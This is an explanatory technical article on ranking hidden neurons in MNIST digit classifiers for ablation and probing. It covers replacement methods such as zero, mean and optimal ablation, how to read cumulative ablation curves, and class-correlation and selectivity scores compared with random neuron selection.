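# Ranking Neurons in MNIST Classifiers for Ablation and Probing, and How the Rankings Compare with Random Selection

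## What it means to rank neurons in a digit classifier

A digit classifier is a program that takes an image of a handwritten digit and outputs which of the ten digits it shows. A neural network does most of its computation for this task in hidden neurons, which are simple units arranged in layers between the image and the answer. Each neuron outputs one number, and a classifier may have a few dozen neurons or many thousands. Researchers must choose which neurons to remove when they want to shrink the network or find out what those neurons contribute, and which to examine when they want to study a few closely. They usually compute a score for every neuron, called the ranking criterion, and sort the neurons by it. Whether the ranking is useful depends on the purpose and on whether the top neurons serve it better than neurons drawn at random.

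### The images and the network

Much of the work on this question uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels and greyscale. The handwriting came from American census workers and high-school students. The makers of MNIST scaled and centred every digit, so a classifier does not have to find the digit in the image.

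Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained a small MNIST network that makes a convenient standard example. Its 784-100-100-10 layout has one input for each pixel of an image, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and one output for each digit. The layers are fully connected, so each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, "neuron" means one channel, the full output of one filter. A single connection weight is not a neuron, although some papers use the word that way.

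A neuron *j* in the first hidden layer turns an image into a number as follows:

$$t_j = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_{p=1}^{784} w_{pj}\,x_p\Big)$$

Here $x_p$ is the brightness of pixel *p*, $w_{pj}$ is the weight on the connection from that pixel, and $b_j$ is a constant called the bias. Training sets the weights and the bias, which then stay fixed. The operation max(0, ·), which replaces negative values with zero, is called ReLU (rectified linear unit). If an image of a seven gives a weighted sum of 2.3 and the bias is −0.8, the neuron outputs 1.5, which is its activation for that image. If an image of a three gives a weighted sum of 0.5, adding the same bias gives −0.3, so the activation is 0. Neurons in the second hidden layer use the same formula, with the first layer's 100 activations replacing the pixels. The ten outputs convert the last set of activations into probabilities, and the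 network's answer is the digit with the highest probability.

### The table of activations

Most ranking criteria start from one table, with a row for every image and a column for every hidden neuron, plus a column for the correct digit. For 12,000 images and the 200 hidden neurons of the example network, that makes 2.4 million activations. Four rows and three columns, with invented numbers, are enough to show how criteria come to disagree:

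| Image | Digit | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Ranking by average activation puts C first and A last. Ranking by correlation with the digit seven puts A first, because only A is active on sevens and inactive on other digits. Activation entropy measures how unpredictable a neuron's output is. If we record only whether each neuron is on or off, A and C get the same score because both are on for half the images. B scores zero because its output never changes. Ranking by weight size requires only the weights, and ranking by response to noise requires a second table made from images of random pixels.

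If the images used for the table were also used to measure the damage from removing neurons, their chance peculiarities would affect both the scores and the damage, and the ranking would look better than it is. Amjad and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training images, leaving 48,000 for training and 12,000 for validation. They computed every neuron's scores from the validation images and measured the effect of removing neurons on the 10,000 test images. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, computed their scores on the training images instead of a separate validation set, but they also kept the test images for measuring damage.

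### Removing neurons, reading them and drawing them at random

Ablation means fixing a neuron's output, usually at zero or at its average, so that it no longer depends on the image. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the ablation damage. In cumulative ablation, the experimenter ablates more and more neurons in ranked order, starting from the top or the bottom, and records the accuracy at each step. If the ranking reflects how much the network uses each neuron, accuracy should fall faster when the top-ranked neurons are ablated first than when the bottom-ranked ones are.

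A probe is a simple classifier trained separately to predict the digit from the activations of a few chosen neurons. It does not change the network.

Ablation and probing experiments both compare the ranked neurons with randomly selected ones. The experimenter draws the same number of neurons at random, several times, and checks whether ablating the ranked neurons does more damage than ablating the random ones, or whether the ranked neurons make a better probe. For a fair comparison, each draw also takes the same number of neurons from each layer as the ranking did.

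### Three meanings of "important"

Papers in this field use "important neuron" to mean at least three different things. A neuron may be predictive, meaning its activation carries information about the digit. It may be damaging to lose, meaning the trained network makes more mistakes without it when all other weights are unchanged. Or it may be irreplaceable, meaning the mistakes persist even after the rest of the network is retrained. A similar ambiguity arises in ranking single weights. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of removal, sensitivity to disturbance and accuracy after retraining, and reports the results separately because a weight that matters by one test may not matter by another.

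A small example shows how these meanings differ. Suppose neurons A and B each output 1 for every seven and 0 for every other digit, so each predicts sevens perfectly. Amjad and colleagues discuss such duplicate neurons as a case that makes any score computed one neuron at a time misleading. Suppose also that the rest of the network simply adds the two activations and classifies an image as a seven when the sum exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, ablating B does no harm, because A alone exceeds it. With a threshold of 1.5, ablating B makes the network miss every seven. Every score computed from the neurons' activations is the same in both cases, even though the damage differs. Retraining can fully repair the second network by doubling the weight on A. B is therefore predictive in both networks, damaging to lose only in the second, and irreplaceable in neither.

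A neuron can also matter to the network without being predictive on its own. Another example from Amjad and colleagues has two classes and two on/off neurons, and an image belongs to the first class exactly when one neuron is on and the other is off. The two neurons together determine the class, but neither carries any information about it alone. A ranking by individual predictiveness therefore puts both at the bottom, even though ablating either one reduces the network to guessing.

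For real networks, Gutknecht and colleagues derived a formula that splits the damage in two. They measured damage as the rise in cross-entropy, a standard training loss that grows as the network gives the correct digit a lower probability:

$$\Delta \text{loss}_j = I(T_j;\,Y \mid T_{\text{rest}}) + \Delta\text{mismatch}$$

The first term is the information about the digit *Y*, in bits, that the layer loses when neuron *j* is removed. No later layer can recover it. The second term is the mismatch that arises because the later weights were fitted to the intact layer and may work poorly on the damaged one. If another neuron exactly duplicates *j*, the first term is zero, so any damage from removing *j* is mismatch, which retraining the later layers can remove. Retraining the earlier layers can recover more, since the remaining neurons may learn to encode the lost information. *Learning from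 Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) makes the same distinction for its ablations: damage under a fixed decoder measures how much that decoder relies on the removed part, but does not show whether a refitted decoder could recover the information.

Experiments have given different answers about whether neurons that better predict the class also matter more to a network's accuracy. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, DeepMind, 2018) reported that neurons active for a single category, such as "cat neurons", were no more important to image classifiers than neurons with no obvious preference. A review by Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, reported that a neuron's class selectivity, which is how much more it responds to its preferred class than to the others, had little relation to the accuracy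 lost on ablation. Amjad and colleagues then found a different result when they compared neurons only with others in the same layer. In their ReLU networks, ablating the neurons with the most information about the class generally did more harm than ablating random ones, though the difference was small in the second hidden layer of the MNIST network.

More recent evidence shows that ablating a neuron can do almost no damage even when the neuron remains predictive. Gutknecht and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers in which three of the hidden layers had only five neurons each, and ablated every neuron in those layers in turn. In ordinary networks, the average loss of test accuracy ranged from 2.8 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. They also trained networks in which one randomly chosen neuron of a layer was silenced at every training step. Because the later layers had learned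 to work without any one neuron, ablating a neuron in such a layer lowered test accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, and a typical piece of digit information was available from at least as many single neurons.

The same gap appears in a much larger set of neurons in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), which looks for neurons in the language model BERT that distinguish machine-written from human text. The study set the selected neurons to their average values and tested a probe already trained on all 9,216 neurons. For five of six text generators, the probe's accuracy barely changed. On GPT-4 text, for example, it fell by 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.01 for random neurons. On the sixth generator it fell by about one point. These results show that other neurons carry the same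 information, but they provide little evidence of which neurons BERT itself uses, because they measure damage to the probe. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of other components of language models, includes this distinction in its definitions. A successful probe establishes that information can be read at some place in the model, but not that the model reads it there.

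A neuron's rank also depends on whether damage is measured over all classes or for a single class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) records both the drop in overall accuracy and the largest drop for any single class for every ablated neuron. Results from Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, show why both measures are useful. They took an MNIST network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons and ablated its first-layer neurons one at a time. The most harmful ablation lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points and ruined the recognition of ones, fours, sevens and nines. Ablating another neuron lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly through errors on ones. That neuron might reasonably rank high for recognizing ones, though it is unremarkable for the task as a whole.

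Early evidence on irreplaceability suggested that large networks recover from almost any damage. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the channels from either of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19, a large photograph classifier. After one pass of retraining through the training images, the network was within one percentage point of its original top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among its five best guesses). Chen and colleagues found an exception in 2026. When they removed the largest tenth of all weights from two convolutional networks, twenty passes of retraining did not restore the accuracy. They traced the lasting harm to a narrow band around the top 0.1 per cent; when they removed other large weights, the networks recovered almost fully. They acknowledge that removing so many large weights also reduces the network's capacity, and they give no estimates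 of variance. Their result concerns individual weights, so it does not establish that any whole neuron is irreplaceable.

### Why MNIST, and what its ease hides

Experimenters use MNIST for this work mainly because it takes little computation. Greydanus (2020), in *Scaling down Deep Learning*, says that a strong classifier can be trained in less than a minute with a few dozen lines of code. Experimenters can therefore repeat a test on many networks. Amjad and colleagues averaged each MNIST result over 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, which helps to separate a property of a ranking criterion from an accident of one network. Experimenters can also test every neuron. Silencing single neurons in a living brain is technically difficult, as Barrett and colleagues point out, but in an artificial network one can silence any neuron and record all the others. Silencing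 each neuron of the example network in turn takes 200 runs through the test images.

Measuring the damage from removing a single neuron is easy, but the effects of single ablations do not add up. Amjad and colleagues note that networks with more neurons than they need often show almost no effect from losing one, and Meyes and colleagues found pairs whose joint removal did more harm than the two separate removals combined. Experimenters therefore have to test sets of neurons, and there are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose 10 neurons out of 200. That is too many to test even on MNIST, so they use a ranking to choose which sets to try.

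MNIST is a very easy task. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, notes that many convolutional networks now get below 0.5 per cent error, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes MNIST as more of a sanity check than a benchmark. Greydanus reports that logistic regression, which has no hidden neurons, reaches 94 per cent accuracy. Simple weighted sums of pixels can therefore separate most of the digits, and a first-layer neuron is a weighted sum of pixels followed by a cut-off at zero. Many neurons are likely to correlate with some digit for that reason alone, including neurons the network could easily do without. On MNIST-1D, a harder substitute that Greydanus built from short one-dimensional signals, logistic regression gets 32 per cent, a fully connected network 68 and a convolutional network 94. A ranking that looks good on MNIST has not been tested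 on a task where the hidden layers make that much difference.

An easy task also lets the experimenter choose how wide to make the layers, and the width affects how much damage ablation does. The largest single-neuron losses above come from layers of 5 and 20 neurons. Amjad and colleagues could ablate the 50 lowest-ranked of the 100 neurons in the second hidden layer with negligible effect, in a network of the same shape trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the MNIST format.

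## Removing neurons and measuring the damage

The result of an ablation experiment depends on which neurons the experimenter removes, how they remove them, and how they measure the damage. Two people who test the same ranking on the same network can therefore reach different conclusions.

### What replaces the activation

Ablation most often replaces a neuron's output with zero. Meyes and colleagues did this in their small MNIST network by setting all of a neuron's incoming weights to zero, which worked because the network used ReLU and had no biases. In other networks, the same procedure can leave a nonzero output. A neuron that keeps a positive bias outputs a constant, and a sigmoid neuron, whose output runs from 0 to 1, outputs 0.5 when its weighted sum is zero. Setting the activation itself to zero avoids this problem.

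Many experimenters use the neuron's average activation instead. Amjad and colleagues point out that replacing neuron *j* by any constant *c* is the same as deleting it and adjusting the bias of every neuron *k* in the next layer:

$$b_k' = b_k + w_{jk}\,c$$

Setting a neuron's activation to zero is equivalent to deleting the neuron. Setting it to its mean is equivalent to deleting the neuron and adding its average contribution to each of the next layer's biases. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) uses this to shrink networks by deleting neurons whose activations vary little and adding their average contributions to the next layer's biases.

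The invented table in the previous section shows how each replacement method can itself cause damage. Neuron B outputs 0.9 for every image, so it carries no information about the digit. Replacing its output with the mean changes nothing, but replacing it with zero shifts the input of every neuron it feeds and may cause errors. Neuron A is active only on sevens. Setting it to zero changes nothing for the other digits and gives sevens the value those digits normally have. Setting it to its mean, 0.675, gives every image moderate evidence of a seven. A third method, resampling, copies the activation from another randomly chosen image, so a three may receive the 1.5 that belongs to a seven.

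Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), separate two sources of damage. Deletion removes the information the activation conveyed about the image. Spoofing is the harm done when the replacement carries misleading information or conflicts with the remaining activations in a way that never occurred in training. In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs and depends entirely on one component. With that component deleted, the sensible output is a probability of one half for each class, which gives a loss of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). Copying the activation from the other input makes the classifier certain of the wrong class, and the loss is infinite.

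To keep spoofing low, Li and Janson choose the constant that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, L\big(M_j(X,a),\, M(X)\big)$$

$M(X)$ is the intact network's output for image *X*, $M_j(X,a)$ is its output when neuron *j* is fixed at *a*, and *L* measures the difference between them. No replacement chosen independently of the image, including zero, the mean or a resampled value, can do less damage on average than the best constant. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average over the constants it might produce, so it cannot be lower than the damage from the best one.

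To find the constant, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and runs gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the validation loss no longer falls. A neuron in a fully connected MNIST network needs only one number, so an experimenter could try a range of values instead.

Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods was therefore avoidable. The components were whole attention heads and layer blocks, which are much larger than a neuron, so the ratios may be quite different in a digit classifier. If every possible value of a neuron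 is strong evidence for some digit, no constant is neutral, not even the optimal one. The optimal constant may also activate a path through the network that the intact network did not use.

### Zero against the mean

Published studies disagree on whether replacing a neuron's activation with zero or with its mean does more damage. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) cumulatively ablated convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found the mean significantly more damaging. Amjad and colleagues found that this did not hold generally in fully connected networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Zero did less damage in networks trained with dropout, which silences randomly chosen neurons at each training step, and the difference was large in the second hidden layer. In networks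 trained with a penalty on large weights, the mean sometimes did slightly less damage in the first layer, while zero usually did less in the second.

Dropout probably explains part of this pattern. It sets neurons to zero during training, so the later layers are already fitted to zeros. Li and Janson therefore treat zero as a neutral value in networks trained with dropout. They add that dropout encourages a network to spread the same computation over many components, which reduces the damage from losing any one of them.

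The CIFAR-10 result may be partly due to how Morcos and colleagues computed the mean. A convolutional channel outputs a grid of numbers, and they averaged each position in the grid separately. They therefore replaced the channel's output with a fixed average pattern, which may not resemble any pattern the channel normally produces.

A more general reason is that the mean is the best constant only under special conditions. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) approximates the loss around each actual activation by a parabola and derives the constant that raises the loss least:

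$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s a_s}{\sum_s h_s} - \frac{\sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}$$

For image *s*, $a_s$ is the neuron's activation, and $g_s$ and $h_s$ are the slope and curvature of the loss as a function of that activation. If the curvature is the same for every image and the slopes sum to zero, $c^*$ is the unweighted mean activation. If the curvature is largest on images where the neuron is off, the first term moves towards zero, and zero may be a better replacement than the mean.

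The damage also depends on the activation function. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) replaced neurons by their means in a small convolutional network, and the loss rose up to seven times more with tanh neurons than with ReLU neurons. A tanh neuron whose outputs are mostly at its two extremes may have a mean in the middle, a value it almost never outputs. In the attention layers of a vision transformer, by contrast, most activations centre on zero. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, replaced the activations of a random half of these neurons. Accuracy fell from 80.3 to 48.7 per cent when the replacement was either zero or the mean, and to 39.3 per cent when it was activations taken from images of random pixels.

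*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a scale for comparing replacement values and applies it to language models. The scale uses two inputs from opposite classes. A dose of +1 leaves a component's activation unchanged, 0 puts it midway between its values on the two inputs, and −1 gives it its value on the other input. Neuron A's activation is 1.5 on the image of a seven and 0.0 on the image of a three, so zero ablation is a dose of +1 for the three and −1 for the seven. Using the table's mean instead gives doses of +0.1 for the three and −0.1 for the seven, which puts both close to the midpoint. But half the images in that small table are sevens, compared with about a tenth in MNIST. The mean of such a neuron on MNIST would be about 0.14, so zero and mean ablation would have nearly the same effect. The two can differ greatly only for neurons whose average activation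 is well above zero, typically those active on many images.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the conflict remains partly unexplained. A practical response is to repeat the test with another replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that its ranking of language-model components stayed stable under zero, mean, resampled and Gaussian random replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which describes zero as an arbitrary value, repeated its main experiments with the mean. The choice of replacement can matter a great deal when few components remain. When *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a small set of language-model components and replaced the rest, the original prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zero and in 3 per cent with resampling, partly because zero also removed components that opposed the prediction.

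### One neuron, many neurons and whole layers

Ablating neurons one at a time often causes too little damage to rank them. Even in the 20-neuron first layer studied by Meyes and colleagues, removing one neuron lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, and removing each of three others had a similarly small effect. Amjad and colleagues therefore chose cumulative ablation.

A different weakness of cumulative ablation is that the drop in accuracy from removing the thirtieth neuron depends on which 29 were removed before it, so the drop measures what that neuron adds to the remaining network. The same neuron may cause a large drop when removed late in one order but none when removed early in another. To measure how a network responds to losing neurons in general, experimenters therefore average over many random orders.

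To build a greedy order, the experimenter tries removing each remaining neuron at every step, then removes the one whose loss does the most damage. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* did this for single classes in AlexNet, trained to recognize 365 kinds of place in photographs. Removing five channels lowered the accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 per cent on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40 per cent. Removing random channels made a negligible difference. Choosing 10 neurons out of 200 with the greedy method takes 1,955 runs through the test images, whereas a ranking computed from activations needs only one.

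The result also depends on whether neurons are ranked within one layer or across the whole network. If every neuron in the first hidden layer is held constant, no information about the image reaches the second, and the network gives the same answer for every image, however many second-layer neurons remain. Accuracy will therefore collapse if a whole-network ranking happens to remove all of one layer early. This happened in dropout networks when Amjad and colleagues removed the neurons with the least information about the class. Nearly all of those neurons were in the first layer, and accuracy collapsed as the number removed approached the size of that layer. The test had mostly compared layers, so they then ablated each layer separately.

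### What counts as damage

Overall accuracy can hide the loss of a class. In the place classifier, removing one channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent on youth hostels and by 15 per cent on bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, losing one entirely lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. On MNIST, losing one digit lowers it by about ten points, so the loss is easier to see in the overall figure.

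Damage can be very uneven between digits. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, trained a convolutional network to 99.0 per cent accuracy on MNIST and removed random parts of one layer at a time. Removing 10 per cent of a layer made little difference. When they removed half, the damage, averaged over 100 random draws, was greatest for sevens and smallest for threes. They suggest that the network uses more capacity for sevens or represents threes more redundantly, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Digits that the intact network classified less accurately were not significantly more vulnerable.

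Removing a neuron can raise accuracy on some digits. In the smaller network from 2019, removing one neuron lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7 points. A neuron's largest drop in accuracy on any one digit tends to be above zero even if the neuron does nothing, because it is the largest of ten figures that each vary by chance.

Accuracy and loss can also rank neurons differently. Suppose an ablation lowers the probability of the correct digit from 0.99 to 0.60. The answer is still correct, so accuracy does not change, but cross-entropy rises from 0.01 to 0.51. A drop from 0.55 to 0.45 may turn a correct answer into a wrong one while raising the loss by only 0.20. Loss measures damage that does not change accuracy, which is useful when removing a single neuron has little effect.

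Loss also gives a rough check for spoofing. A ten-digit classifier that has no information about an image can give each digit a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30. If the average loss after ablation is higher than that, missing information cannot be the whole cause, because the network is now assigning high probability to wrong digits. With 1,000 classes, the corresponding loss is 6.91. Pochinkov and colleagues recorded losses between 6.99 and 7.13 after removing 90 per cent of the attention neurons from their vision transformer, depending on the replacement.

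The loss can compare the ablated network's output with either the true digit or the intact network's output. Li and Janson prefer the intact output because they want to explain what the network does, including its mistakes. Damage measured this way is never negative, though it can be when measured against the true digits, as with the improved fives. The true digits are the natural standard for someone who wants to shrink a classifier.

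### Damage after retraining

To test whether neurons are irreplaceable, the experimenter retrains the network after removing them and then measures the damage. The removed parts must stay at zero during retraining. Chen and colleagues, who removed individual weights rather than whole neurons, used a mask to do this. They also retrained networks from which they had removed the same number of weights at random. Without a random comparison, a full recovery might only show that the network was larger than it needed to be.

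Meyes and colleagues also repeatedly removed a random quarter of the channels in one layer of VGG-19, retraining the network after each removal. They froze the layers before the damaged one, so any recovery had to come from deeper in the network. With about 80 per cent of the channels removed, top-5 accuracy was still within four percentage points of the original. A ranking tested only after this much retraining may have little damage left to predict, even if it identifies the neurons the original network relied on.

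### Reading a cumulative curve

A cumulative curve plots accuracy against the share of neurons removed. It starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance, about 10 per cent on MNIST. The area under the curve summarizes it as the average accuracy over the whole removal. With these invented accuracies, in per cent, a ranking works as intended:

| Order of removal | 0% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
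|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked first | 98 | 97 | 94 | 70 | 10 | 0.79 |
| Random | 98 | 95 | 80 | 45 | 10 | 0.69 |
| Highest-ranked first | 98 | 80 | 45 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |

The area is the average, over the four intervals, of the mean accuracy at each interval's two ends. A small area when the highest-ranked neurons are removed is evidence for the ranking, as is a large area when the lowest-ranked are removed.

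Very different curves can have the same area. Suppose that removing neurons a quarter at a time gives accuracies of 98, 98, 60, 13 and 10 percent in one network and 98, 75, 60, 36 and 10 percent in another. Both curves have an area of 0.56, but removing the first quarter leaves the first network's accuracy unchanged and lowers the second's by 23 points. Someone who wants to remove a quarter of the neurons should therefore read the curve at that point. Areas from different networks are also hard to compare unless the experimenter adjusts for the networks' starting accuracies.

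### Shuffled labels and added noise

The random curve depends on what the network has learned. Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, some on the true labels and others on labels that had been partly or entirely shuffled at random. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorizing each image's label. The researchers then set neurons from both layers to zero in ten random orders and measured accuracy on the training images, because memorized random labels do not help with new images. All the networks started close to 100 per cent.

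The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy significantly faster, although a larger share of shuffled labels did not always produce a faster drop. Morcos and colleagues reason that memorizing uses more of a network's capacity than learning the regularities of handwriting, so a randomly chosen neuron is more likely to matter in a network that memorizes. A steep drop may therefore reflect how the network solved its task, and a ranking's curve means little without the curve for removing randomly chosen neurons from the same network.

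In wider networks trained with 10, 20 or 30 per cent dropout, accuracy barely fell until the experimenters had removed about that share of the neurons. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels again lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels. A memorizing network can withstand dropout by storing just enough copies of each piece of information, but further ablation eventually removes them all.

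Ablation tests only one neuron's axis at a time, and a network might also rely on particular combinations of activations. To test this, Morcos and colleagues left every neuron in place and added random noise to all of them:

$$\tilde t_j = t_j + \varepsilon_j, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\,\sigma_j^2)$$

Here $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of neuron *j*'s activation over the training images, and the experimenters gradually raise $\alpha$. The noise is scaled to each neuron because noise of size 1 would hardly disturb a neuron whose activations range from 0 to 20, but would swamp one whose activations range from 0 to 0.5. Over ten runs, the MNIST networks trained on shuffled labels were again substantially more sensitive to the noise.

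Adding noise ablates a neuron only partially, because the original activation is still part of the output. The noise can also push a ReLU neuron's output below zero, a value the neuron never normally produces. The experiment disturbed all the neurons together, so its results can be used to compare networks but not to rank the neurons within one. Ranking them would require adding the scaled noise to one neuron, or one chosen set, at a time.

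## Ranking by correlation with the digit class

Class correlation measures how closely a neuron's activation follows the presence of one digit. Ranking by it selects neurons for study or ablation that respond mainly to one class, such as a neuron that is active on sevens and inactive on other digits. Since 2018, several experiments have found that neurons with a strong preference for one class matter little to overall accuracy, although some matter considerably to accuracy on that class.

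### The score for one neuron and one digit

To score neuron *j* against digit *k*, give each image *i* a label $y_{ik}$, which is 1 if the image shows that digit and 0 if it does not. The class correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the activations $t_{ij}$ and these labels:

$$r_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i (t_{ij}-\bar t_j)(y_{ik}-\bar y_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_{ij}-\bar t_j)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (y_{ik}-\bar y_k)^2}}$$

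Because the label has only two values, the formula simplifies to:

$$r_{jk} = \frac{\mu_{jk}-\mu_{j,\text{rest}}}{\sigma_j}\,\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

Here $\mu_{jk}$ is the neuron's mean activation on digit *k*, $\mu_{j,\text{rest}}$ is its mean on all other images, $\sigma_j$ is its standard deviation over all images, and $p_k$ is the share of images that show the digit. On MNIST that share is about a tenth, so $\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$ is about 0.3. In the invented four-image table, half the images are sevens, so it is 0.5. Neuron A averages 1.35 on sevens and 0 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so its correlation with seven is 0.99. Neuron C averages 1.0 on both groups, so its correlation with seven is 0, but its correlation with three is 0.58.

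Each digit needs its own 0/1 label, because correlating activations with the digit's numerical value would treat an eight as four times a two. A neuron active only on fours and fives would then score about zero.

A negative correlation means that the neuron is less active on the digit than on other images. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on every seven and 1 on everything else. Its correlation with seven is −1, and the next layer can use it to recognize sevens by giving it a negative weight. The neuron's highest positive correlation with any digit is only 0.11, so it comes near the bottom of a ranking by signed correlation and at the top of a ranking by absolute value. Ranking by absolute value is better for finding neurons that carry information about sevens, unless the aim is to find only those that are more active on sevens.

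The formula fails for a neuron whose output never changes, such as neuron B in the table or a "dead" ReLU neuron that outputs 0 for every image. Its standard deviation is zero, so the calculation divides zero by zero. Many programs then return "not a number", which can end up at the top of the list if the sorting code doesn't handle it. Giving constant neurons a score of zero avoids this and is reasonable because they carry no information about the digit.

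Correlation does not depend on the scale of a neuron's activations, so a neuron with tiny outputs and negligible influence on the next layer can still rank first. Correlation also measures only linear relationships. If a neuron outputs 1 on every seven, 0 on half of the other images and 2 on the other half, its activation identifies sevens perfectly, but its correlation with seven is zero. Mutual information, which the next section covers, would detect this relationship.

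Chance is a smaller problem, because with 12,000 images the correlation of an unrelated neuron typically differs from zero by only about 0.01. Even among the 2,000 scores for 200 neurons and ten digits, chance alone would rarely produce a value above 0.04. Nearly every neuron with a visible preference will pass a statistical significance test, so the test is little help in choosing among them.

### From ten scores to one ranking

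Each neuron has ten class correlations, one per digit. One way to get a single ranking is to rank neurons by their largest correlation. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* does this for place and object classifiers, using the probability that the network assigns to a class instead of the 0/1 label. This score reflects the network's predictions, including its mistakes. In an MNIST classifier that is 98 or 99 per cent accurate, the probability-based and label-based scores should usually be close.

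In a ranking by the largest score, neurons for a few classes can take most of the top places. In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, Meyes and colleagues found in 2020 that more than twice as many neurons were most selective for trousers as for the next class they examined. The top 20 neurons in such a network might cover only some of the ten classes.

The experimenter can instead rank the neurons separately for each digit and take, say, the top five from each list. Some neurons will appear on more than one list, such as one that responds to both fours and nines. Separate lists make the ranking easier to test, because ablating the top neurons on a digit's list should reduce accuracy on that digit in particular.

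### The class selectivity index

Much of the evidence about class preference and ablation damage uses a different score. Morcos and colleagues adapted the class selectivity index from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity}_j = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's mean activation on the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean on all the other classes. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. It stays within this range only when activations cannot be negative, as with ReLU. A dead neuron again gives zero divided by zero. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a millionth to the denominator, which gives dead neurons a score of 0.

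The index and the correlation can disagree sharply. The following invented neurons each see 1,000 images, 100 of each digit:

| Neuron's output | Strongest correlation with any digit | Class selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on every seven, 0 otherwise | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 on a single image of a seven, 0 otherwise | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 0.88 on every seven, 0.78 otherwise | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0 on every seven, 1 otherwise | −1.00 | 0.06 |
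| 1 on every four and nine, 0 otherwise | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The neuron that responds to one image gets a perfect selectivity score because the index uses only class means, and its mean on every other digit is zero. Its correlation with the class is low because it doesn't respond to the other 99 sevens. The neuron that outputs 0.88 or 0.78 separates sevens perfectly, and the next layer's biases can cancel the constant 0.78, but that constant makes the denominator of the index large, which lowers the score. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) used cases like these in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* to argue that the index can be misleadingly high or misleadingly low.

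They found the same problem in AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. One neuron had a selectivity of 0.92 for monarch butterflies, yet its activation was zero on 5.8 per cent of the butterfly images. In the last hidden layer, the average selectivity was 0.848 for a neuron's preferred class and 0.831 for its second choice. One neuron scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. Many of these neurons are inactive on most images, so their average activation over the other classes is close to zero, and any class that activates them even occasionally gets a high score.

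More recent work supports using correlation to describe what a neuron responds to. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring how well a label fits a neuron. One test deletes half of the correct labels at random, which should lower a sound score. For the perfect seven detector in the table, the correlation drops from 1.00 to 0.69, while the difference between the two means, the numerator of the selectivity index, drops only from 1.00 to 0.95. Correlation was one of five scores that passed both this test and another that adds wrong labels, while the difference in means failed at least one. These tests concern whether a label describes a neuron correctly, which need not predict the damage from ablating it.

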